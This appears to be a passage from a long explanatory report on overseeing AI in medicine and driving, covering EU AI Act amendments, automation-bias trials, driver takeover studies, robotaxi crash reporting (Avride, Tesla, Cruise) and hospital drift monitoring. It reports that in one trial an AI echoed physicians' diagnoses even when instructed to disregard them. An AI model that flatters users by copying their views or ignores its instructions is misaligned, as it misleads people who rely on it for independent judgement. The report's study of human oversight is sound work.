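| Who sets the limits | The manufacturer | The standard | Lawmakers |

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, set fixed deadlines instead of the flexible ones proposed earlier, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that systems already on the market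 by then have to comply only if their makers substantially change the design. A hospital could therefore keep using an older diagnostic program that has never met the new requirements.

Self-driving cars are mostly exempt from these duties. COBALT lists vehicles under the August 2028 date, but the Act puts vehicle law in a separate group, Section B of its first annex. Only a few articles of the Act apply to AI in that group, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The detailed requirements for these cars have to come from vehicle law. Vehicles already need official approval before sale, so the exemption doesn't mean that EU lawmakers consider driving less dangerous than hiring.

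The amendments also move the Act further towards judging particular uses. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, a component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. This sensibly exempts software that only improves convenience. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that features that merely assist users or improve performance avoid automatic high-risk status only if their failure would not endanger health or safety.

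Without that safeguard, companies could avoid the rules by claiming less for a product, much as some makers of mole apps relied on disclaimers. The particular use is the better basis for deciding where the rules apply, because it determines who gets hurt and how badly. But regulators should judge that use by what people can be expected to do with the product, not only by the purpose its maker declares.

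## Whether a person catches the error in time

An error does harm only if nobody stops it, so the expected-harm formula includes the chance that people miss it. To stop an error, a person must be paying attention and have enough time to act, information that shows something is wrong, the skill to recognize the problem, and the authority to overrule the system.

An error can get through if a person lacks the time, skill, authority or attention to catch it. People who ask a chatbot about a headache have plenty of time to consider the answer, but few have the skill to judge it. A robotaxi passenger may see deep water ahead but have no authority to take the wheel. Uber's operator in Tempe had that authority but was looking at her phone. The remote worker in Austin had the authority to keep a Waymo car waiting for a school bus but gave the car wrong information.

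Diagnosis and driving differ most in how much time a person has to catch an error. At 50 km/h (31 mph), a car covers about 21 meters in the 1.5 seconds a driver might take to react, and hard braking takes roughly another 14 meters. A radiologist can read a scan again the next day or ask a colleague. But the extra time helps only if the radiologist has a reason to look again, and a plausible wrong answer doesn't provide one. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can let an error through no matter how much time there is.

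### Wrong advice and trained doctors

In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in one group's suggestions and none in the other's. Diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them.

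About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The planted errors could hardly have affected the others, so the drop among those who consulted it was probably closer to 17 percentage points than 12. The course clearly did not fully protect the physicians from the errors, but how much it helped is unknown because the study had no untrained group.

The drop may have little to do with AI, since a misleading note from a colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial can't rule this out because its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, provides for only two groups, and both got their advice from ChatGPT.

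To settle whether automation bias explains the drop, researchers would need two more groups of doctors, one given the same wrong suggestions, word for word, under a human colleague's name, and one given the correct suggestions under that name. They could then compare how far the errors lowered scores under each label. If the drop was 11.6 points under both, the doctors were reacting to bad advice, whatever its source. If it was only 5 points under the colleague's name, automation bias would account for the other 6.6. Comparing two drops takes about four times as many people as measuring one drop with the same precision, so the trial would need around 176 physicians.

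The more accurate group in the trial received correct suggestions, so part of the gap between the groups may come from that help. A comparison with a group that received no advice would show whether doctors do worse with a mistaken chatbot than without one.

How to keep doctors from accepting an AI's wrong diagnosis depends on why they accept it. Researchers have tried warning doctors about AI and having them commit to their own diagnosis first. Warnings should help if doctors defer to machines in particular, but committing first may work better if any confident advice sways them.

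### Warnings, and who goes first

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians again had six cases and optional advice, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. The researchers averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

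The warnings probably do help, but the benefit could be small, and the trial can't show which warnings helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light turns green and the doctor has one more reason to trust the wrong answer. Half the cases contained errors, so the physicians had far more reason to stay alert than they would with a tool that is usually right.

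The way a model presents its advice also affects whether a person catches its errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists relied on a model more appropriately when it explained its reasoning step by step. When it gave them a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, they were more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

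Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared physicians who saw an AI's opinion before giving their own with physicians who saw it afterward. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with doctors. Physicians in the second group first answered with their usual resources, such as medical websites, and then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both groups, the system could then compare the two opinions and criticize each diagnosis.

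Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for the answers they had given without it. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most affect a patient. Some of the AI-second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI.

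When the AI's opinion came second, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI. In 14 of 29 sampled cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI had answered first, this happened in only 1 of 29. The influence sometimes persisted even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A doctor who shares a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has largely copied the doctor's view. To avoid this, the system should form its opinion before it receives the doctor's, even if the doctor doesn't see that opinion until later.

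### How long drivers take to resume control

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when they reach their limits. *Takeover time* is the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In data from four manufacturers' real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds, possibly because the people in them were expecting trouble. At 50 km/h, a car travels 16 meters in 1.14 seconds and 38 meters in 2.72.

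If a car allows only the average time, many drivers won't have enough, because some take much longer. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds, so some probably needed more than six. But Liang and colleagues found that while takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, they get worse again when drivers have far too much. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, for example. Liang's team suggests that cars should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin.

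The danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, in cars with *partial automation*, driver assistance that controls both steering and speed. They measured *time to collision*, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing.

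In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. The danger continued briefly even when drivers braked or steered to avoid the car ahead. In events with braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since a car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect. But a test that stops measuring at the driver's first action will underestimate how early that action has to come.

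Many takeover studies measure how people respond to an alarm. But a system that has misjudged the road often gives no alarm, because it has not detected a problem, so the driver first has to notice the mistake. The drivers in Wang and Zhou's data often did, but the data covers only takeovers, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

### How attention fades

Drivers find it harder to notice a mistake as they get used to the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave ten people a Volvo with partial automation for a month. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers using the automation were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning, and 17 times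 as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures are imprecise because the study had only ten drivers.

Drivers in later studies behaved similarly. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 people who also drove Volvos for a month. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off. One group was distracted in this way for more than 30% of the time it drove with the automation on.

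Another 14 people drove a Tesla that reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated, but they also looked away from the road more often around the reminders. The reminders got people to move the wheel, which is a poor substitute for watching the road. When NHTSA investigated about two million Teslas, it was also concerned that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent crashes caused by disengaged drivers (*ODI Resume*, 2024).

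A February 2024 crash on a San Antonio interstate shows how much time an inattentive driver can lose. A Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free partial automation, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the road gave a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. By a rough calculation, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time could have lost eight of those seconds and still stopped. At night, it may take several seconds to tell that a car ahead isn't moving, but another driver changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

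The Ford driver had been looking at the car's central screen for directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about one second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. The car had warned him to watch the road twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But even a brief glance ahead reset the timer for these warnings, so a driver who alternated four seconds on the screen with 0.2 seconds on the road could look away 95% of the time without triggering one.

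### The Avride crashes

The drivers in these studies were members of the public, but trained operators also fail to prevent crashes. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars from Avride, a self-driving car company that offers rides through Uber in Dallas. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that in all 16 crashes, the automated driving system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. Only one of the crash reports mentions that the operator tried to intervene, according to Jones's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (KERA News).

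In some of the crashes, the operators may have had so little time that paying closer attention would not have helped much. Avride recalled the software in 223 cars in August 2026 because it could make them veer or change lanes into a neighboring vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride wrote that these sudden moves could leave the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively".

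Sudden lane changes don't explain all the crashes. NHTSA's videos also show cars failing to slow for stopped vehicles and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One car hit a dumpster. An attentive operator could usually see a dumpster several seconds ahead, but can't tell whether the car will brake for it and might wait too long to find out. Suppose a car at 50 km/h usually starts braking 40 meters from an obstacle, and an operator needs 35 meters to react and stop. An operator who waits to see whether the car will brake has only 5 meters, or about a third of a second, to decide.

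Avride said in The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes* that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the incidents. The company declined to say whether the operators could have prevented them. An operator may have intervened even if the report doesn't mention it.

The crashes can't show how much protection the operators provide, because crashes that operators prevent aren't reported. The operators would have caught 99% of the dangerous errors if they had prevented 1,584 other crashes, but only 20% if they had prevented four. For the recall, Avride reviewed its records of near misses and of times when the automated system disengaged. A catch rate would have to be calculated from those records.

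Avride had fixed the lane-change problem by April 27, before the investigation opened, by restricting when its cars may change lanes. It later added a warning of possible collisions, which could help the operator react sooner. But Avride attributes the defect to wrong maneuvers that the software could make "with high confidence", so the warning will help most if it can detect a danger that the rest of the software has misjudged.

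### Why a more reliable system can have a worse supervisor

People search less carefully for things they rarely find. The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes cites laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the scenes contained a hazard, people could detect sudden, obvious hazards from clips of less than half a second. When only 1% of the scenes contained one, they missed 57% of the hazards. Someone supervising a reliable car is in a similar position, since almost every time they check, nothing is wrong. Each uneventful trip also gives them more reason to trust the car.

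The number of errors that get through depends on both the system and the person supervising it. In an invented example, one car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who has learned to expect them, catches 99%, so one mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. A better car makes one only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches 80%, so one gets through every 50,000 miles. The more reliable car is therefore twice as dangerous, and its driver would have to catch 90% of its mistakes to match the first car.

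Greater reliability does not always make supervised driving more dangerous. A car that made a dangerous mistake only once in a million miles would be safer than either of these, even if its driver slept the whole way. The risk is greatest in between, when a system is good enough for people to stop watching but still makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. A company that measures how well its operators supervise an early version can't assume they will do as well with a later one.

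### Two imperfect checkers

A second checker can prevent many errors even if it makes many of its own. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that when a person and an AI both look for hazards in a laboratory, an accident requires both to miss the same hazard. Critics had called such AI unsafe because it found fewer than 70% of hazards. If a person misses 20% of hazards, an AI misses 30%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Under the same assumption, if the person is tired and misses 50%, the AI would cut the misses to 15%.

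The AI's errors and the person's are seldom fully independent, because some signs, such as a faint shadow on a scan, are hard for both to see. Of the 30% of hazards that the AI misses, those that the person also misses go undetected.

| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 6% |
| 50% (some hazards are hard for both) | 15% |
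| 67% (the AI finds nothing the person would miss) | 20% |
| 80% (the person has come to rely on the AI) | 24% |

A person who misses 20% of hazards when working alone can miss at most two-thirds of the 30% that the AI misses, because two-thirds of 30% is 20%. So if the person works exactly as before, adding the AI can't increase the number of missed hazards. The last row is possible only if the AI has changed how the person works, for example if they stop looking once the AI reports nothing. Radpour also considers uncritical deference the most dangerous case.

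These figures assume that the person acts on every correct warning. If the person dismissed a quarter of the AI's warnings about hazards they had missed, the 6% would rise to 9.5%. False alarms make such dismissals more likely, and a second checker adds false alarms. If the person and the AI each wrongly flagged 10% of harmless situations, independently of each other, together they would flag 19%. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience, which understates the problem in a hospital ward with 24 false sepsis alerts for every true one.

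Radpour's argument is strongest when the person keeps doing the whole job and the AI checks it. Everett's trial supports this argument because physicians did better with an imperfect AI than without one. In a supervised car, the AI drives and the person only checks, so the person's attention depends on how well the car seems to be doing.

An automatic backup isn't subject to boredom, but it can miss the same hazards as the system it backs up. The Ford in San Antonio also had automatic emergency braking, a separate function meant to stop the car when a crash is imminent. The NTSB found that Ford's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary car at highway speed at night. Neither BlueCruise nor the emergency braking slowed the car, and the driver, who was the only remaining safeguard, was looking at the screen.

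## How failures are noticed, reported and corrected

When a robotaxi hits a parked truck, its sensors record the impact, and it is clear which vehicle was involved. If diagnostic software misses a tumor, the tumor may take years to cause symptoms. By then the patient may be at another hospital, and the old record shows only that a radiologist signed a report calling the scan clear. To trace the miss to the software, someone would have to find the tumor on the old scan, then work out what the program displayed that day and which version was running.

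Companies can overlook crashes too, especially in privately owned cars with driver assistance. Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It learned of another fatal crash, in Philadelphia, after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. But people at the scene of each crash knew at once that something had gone wrong.

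### How many patients it takes to notice a decline

Suppose a program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% after a hospital buys a new scanner. Out of 100 sick patients, the program now misses about 20 instead of 10. If 1% of the patients scanned have the disease, the hospital has to scan about 10,000 patients to see 100 sick ones. The number of misses also varies by chance, so the hospital can't investigate every small rise. If it investigates when it counts 16 or more misses in 100 sick patients, it has a 4% chance of a false alarm while sensitivity is still 90%, and an 87% chance of noticing the fall to 80%.

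To find 100 sick patients at a prevalence of 1%, the hospital has to follow about 10,000 people. The program will have cleared most of them, and all the misses are in that group. A hospital that scans 2,000 people a year would need five years. If missed cases take a year to be discovered, it would need six, and by then the program would have missed about 12 more patients than at its old sensitivity. Detecting a fall of only five points would take nearly four times as many patients.

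Counting the cases the program finds is much easier but hardly helps. The count would drop from about 90 to about 80 per 10,000 people, and it commonly varies by nine or ten through chance alone.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their results. If 200 hospitals of this size used the same program and had the same decline, together they would scan 10,000 people in about nine days. But they would still have to wait a year to learn which of the cleared patients were ill, and in that year the program would miss 400 more people than it did before the decline.

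### What companies must report about crashes

The main source of information about automated car crashes in the United States is a reporting order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Deadline | Automated driving system | Partial automation |
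|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, a person taken to the hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |

A company has to report a crash even if it has heard only an unverified allegation of one. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

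Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates that companies will have to report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year. The agency also plans to make the reporting order a permanent regulation.

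### What the reports leave out

The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a company doesn't have to report under it when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus while children are boarding without hitting anything. Manufacturers must separately report safety defects, and NHTSA can still investigate incidents that involve no impact. But the agency depends on complaints and news stories to learn of many of these incidents, as it did when it opened the school-bus investigation.

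In 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. A large fleet could have many near misses to report, and someone would have to define what counts as one. But near misses are far more common than crashes, so reports of them could reveal a defect before anyone is hurt.

The order also leaves out most crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated car and causes minor damage. NHTSA wanted to filter out crashes where the automated car was standing still. The filter can also remove useful evidence, because a car that keeps braking for no reason will get hit from behind. NHTSA acknowledges that automated cars can contribute to crashes even when stationary, but it expects to learn more from severe crashes.

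Companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from crash reports alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* (2026) warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. The agency describes the order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies. It can demand mileage figures once it opens an investigation.

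Some failures that don't cause crashes may eventually fall under other rules. According to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies in 2026 to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews. Morrison also wants standards for how automated cars behave on the road, and tests to measure that behavior, before President Trump's term ends.

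### Tesla's redacted reports

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and redacted every written account for most of a year. No other operator of an automated driving system did so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* (2026). Tesla argued that competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress.

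Early in 2026, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reported that the cars had hit vehicles and fixed objects, but readers couldn't tell who was to blame. In May, Tesla released the accounts of all 17 crashes reported up to March. Electrek's summaries of them can be sorted as follows.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
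| A car reversed into the moving Tesla | 1 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |
| The automated system hit an object or a parked truck | 5 |
| A remote worker drove the Tesla into an object | 2 |
| The Tesla hit a curb after a tire was punctured | 1 |

Tesla had therefore been hiding a good deal of information that was in its favor. It had also been hiding that two of the crashes happened after a remote worker took over a stopped car. In July 2025, a remote worker drove a car over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another drove into a construction barricade. Someone who knew only the number of crashes would probably have blamed the automated system for both. At other companies, remote workers typically advise the software and don't drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

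In five crashes, the automated system hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a utility pole, a curb and the bed of a tow truck. All five happened at 18 mph or less and caused only property damage. In each, the car misjudged the space around it. The public and outside researchers couldn't have seen this pattern with the written accounts redacted, but NHTSA could, because a company that claims confidentiality still has to give the agency the full text.

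Tesla still redacts some of its crash reports. By November 2026 its Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi, had been in eight reported crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* explains that four happened in the Austin robotaxi service, at 5 mph or less and without injuries. The other four, which Tesla reports as driver-assistance crashes, involved test cars with a human driver. Tesla redacted the accounts of those four, which include the two crashes with injuries and a collision at 53 mph.

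AutoGuide counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports. Tesla has published a figure of 3.11 million driverless miles, which excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board. Many of the crashes, including all 17 in the table, happened with a monitor on board, so dividing 43 by 3.11 million would not give a meaningful crash rate.

Consumer Reports argued in May 2026 that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA kept the rule. A company may have a fair claim to secrecy about how its software works, but disclosing that a car hit a fence seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

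### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Readers can see that a redacted report is missing information, but Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, filed an incomplete report that looked complete. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet, severely injuring her. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, but it was dangerous here because the software was wrong about what had happened.

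The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024). That afternoon Cruise filed its written report, which also left out the dragging, although it gave NHTSA the full video the same day. A second report on October 11 also omitted it. NHTSA found that Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the order on November 3.

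By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's driverless permit. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report that Cruise commissioned. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software and later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, Newsday reported. In November 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

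It is less clear than the penalties suggest that Cruise meant to deceive anyone. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Cruise also handed over the full video, which fits poorly with a plan to hide the dragging. But it left its inaccurate written account uncorrected for a month, and it later accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. That admission should count for more than an early finding by a firm Cruise had hired.

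NHTSA could compare Cruise's report with a video, but it often starts with only the company's description. When commenters asked in 2026 for independent checks of the reports, NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints. These comparisons work best for a crash with witnesses in a large city.

### Reports about medical devices

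The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 medical devices with AI by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues, and its list passed 1,200 that summer. Many have little published evidence behind them. Guan's team cites a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. This system suits failures like a stopped pump or a broken wire, but it seldom captures a wrong output, because somebody first has to suspect the software. When a program and a radiologist both miss a tumor, the miss looks like the radiologist's error. Even a doctor who suspects the program may not consider one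 miss a malfunction, since a program with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one tumor in ten.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the FDA's adverse-event reports for about 950 devices that use AI. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The paper concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A device with no reports may be working well, or its users may never have connected its mistakes with the harm that followed.

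Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because somebody has confirmed the problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the US market after the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial.

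Testing on patients would plausibly have exposed some of these faults before release, but the study can't show that skipping the tests caused the recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies also had more recalls, and these companies may launch earlier, sell more units or watch their products more closely. The study also doesn't show that the other 890 devices worked properly, because a company can't recall a device for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

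In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which measures and data to use, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' behavior affects the results. The FDA said it was not proposing new requirements. The request was still sensible, because the FDA authorizes devices based on evidence gathered before they are widely used. Hospitals also have no equivalent of the crash-reporting order requiring them to count a program's misses.

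### How a hospital monitors for drift

A hospital that wants to know whether its own program is getting worse can compare recent results with a baseline. Guan and colleagues describe the basic rule as

m(f; D_t) < m(f; D_val) − δ,

where m is a measure of performance such as the AUC, f is the model, D_t is the recent data, D_val is the data from the original validation, and δ is the decline the hospital will tolerate. If the AUC was 0.85 at validation and δ is 0.05, an AUC below 0.80 triggers an investigation.

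Checking whether a diagnostic model is still accurate requires the right answer for each recent patient, which may arrive late or never. In the meantime, the hospital can compare the model's inputs, such as patients' ages, the brightness of images or the share of missing laboratory results, with those from an earlier period. It can also compare the outputs. If a program flagged 8% of scans in January and 14% in June, something has changed, though it could be the patients, the scanner or the software.

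Such checks are quick, but they can raise false alarms, for example during an outbreak, when a program should flag more people. They can also miss serious problems. If new guidelines change who counts as having a disease, more of the program's outputs may be wrong even though the scans and outputs look the same as before. Detecting this requires comparing the outputs with up-to-date reference answers.

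A model's risk estimates can drift even while it still ranks patients correctly, so the hospital should also compare predicted risks with actual outcomes. If a model gives 500 patients a risk of about 10% each, about 50 of them should develop the condition. If 75 do, the model is underestimating the risk.

Monitoring average performance does little to catch a single bad input, such as an unreadable image or a laboratory value typed with an extra zero. One such input can produce a confident wrong answer while overall performance stays the same, which Guan's team calls a "hard failure". A hospital needs to catch bad inputs before the model runs, for example by rejecting impossible values.

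When monitoring reveals a decline in a model's performance, developers can retrain it on recent patients, but the model may then lose abilities it had before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. It might improve on common cases while getting worse at a rare disease that hardly appears in the new data. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing old cases into the retraining data, and a hospital can keep a set of rare cases to test every new version on.

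Regulators also have to decide when a changed model needs a new review. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), by an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator, recommends monitoring a device over its whole life and judging drift by features such as its speed and severity. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker sets out in advance which changes it may make and how it will test them. It can then correct expected drift quickly, without a new application each time, but an unforeseen kind of failure will probably fall outside the plan.

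### When treatment changes the result

Monitoring becomes harder when the program works well, because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The program flags 100 patients, including 60 of those 80. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations.

| | If nobody were treated | If doctors treat flagged patients |
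|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| Warnings that look right | 60% | 30% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but it looks worse in the second because the 30 patients saved by treatment look like false alarms. A better treatment would make the model look even worse.

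Retraining on these records could harm patients. The new model would learn that patients like the flagged ones have a 30% risk, even though their risk without treatment is 60%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 40%, the new model would stop flagging them, and doctors might stop treating them in time.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. For example, a sepsis warning can prompt clinicians to order the tests and antibiotics that are later counted as evidence of sepsis. When both effects are present, the hospital can't tell from the records alone whether the measured performance is too high or too low.

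Running the model silently, as two of the sepsis evaluations did, avoids both problems but gives patients no benefit. Hospitals could instead withhold a random share of the alerts and compare the outcomes, which would also show whether the alerts help. Few would do that for a patient at high risk of sepsis, but it is easier to defend for scores near the threshold, where doctors don't know whether an alert does more good than harm.

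A hospital can also introduce the alerts one ward at a time, in random order, and use the wards still waiting as the comparison. That comparison ends once every ward has the alerts, but drift may not begin until years later.

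## Comparison with human doctors and drivers

Even a complete count of an AI system's failures can't show whether people would be better off without it, because the doctors or drivers who would replace it also make mistakes. A *human benchmark* is the error or crash rate of people doing the same task in comparable conditions.

### How to build a fair benchmark

Comparing automated cars with human drivers requires only the number of crashes and miles driven for each group. The hard part is making sure that both sets of figures measure the same thing.

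Robotaxi companies have to report many minor crashes that human drivers often settle between themselves. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and the share is even larger for crashes that only damage property. Comparing all crashes would therefore be biased against robotaxis, so researchers mostly compare injuries and air bag deployments. They can also correct for unreported injury crashes by dividing the police count by 0.68, which turns 68 reported crashes into an estimated 100.

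Human and robotaxi crash rates must also use the same units. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. A fair comparison therefore uses the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

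Location affects the comparison even more. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in its part of San Francisco are in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

Medical researchers can avoid most of these corrections by giving the same scans to a doctor and a program, or by randomly assigning patients to care with or without AI. They still need to use the same reference answers and the same length of follow-up for both sides of the comparison.

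### Waymo's record

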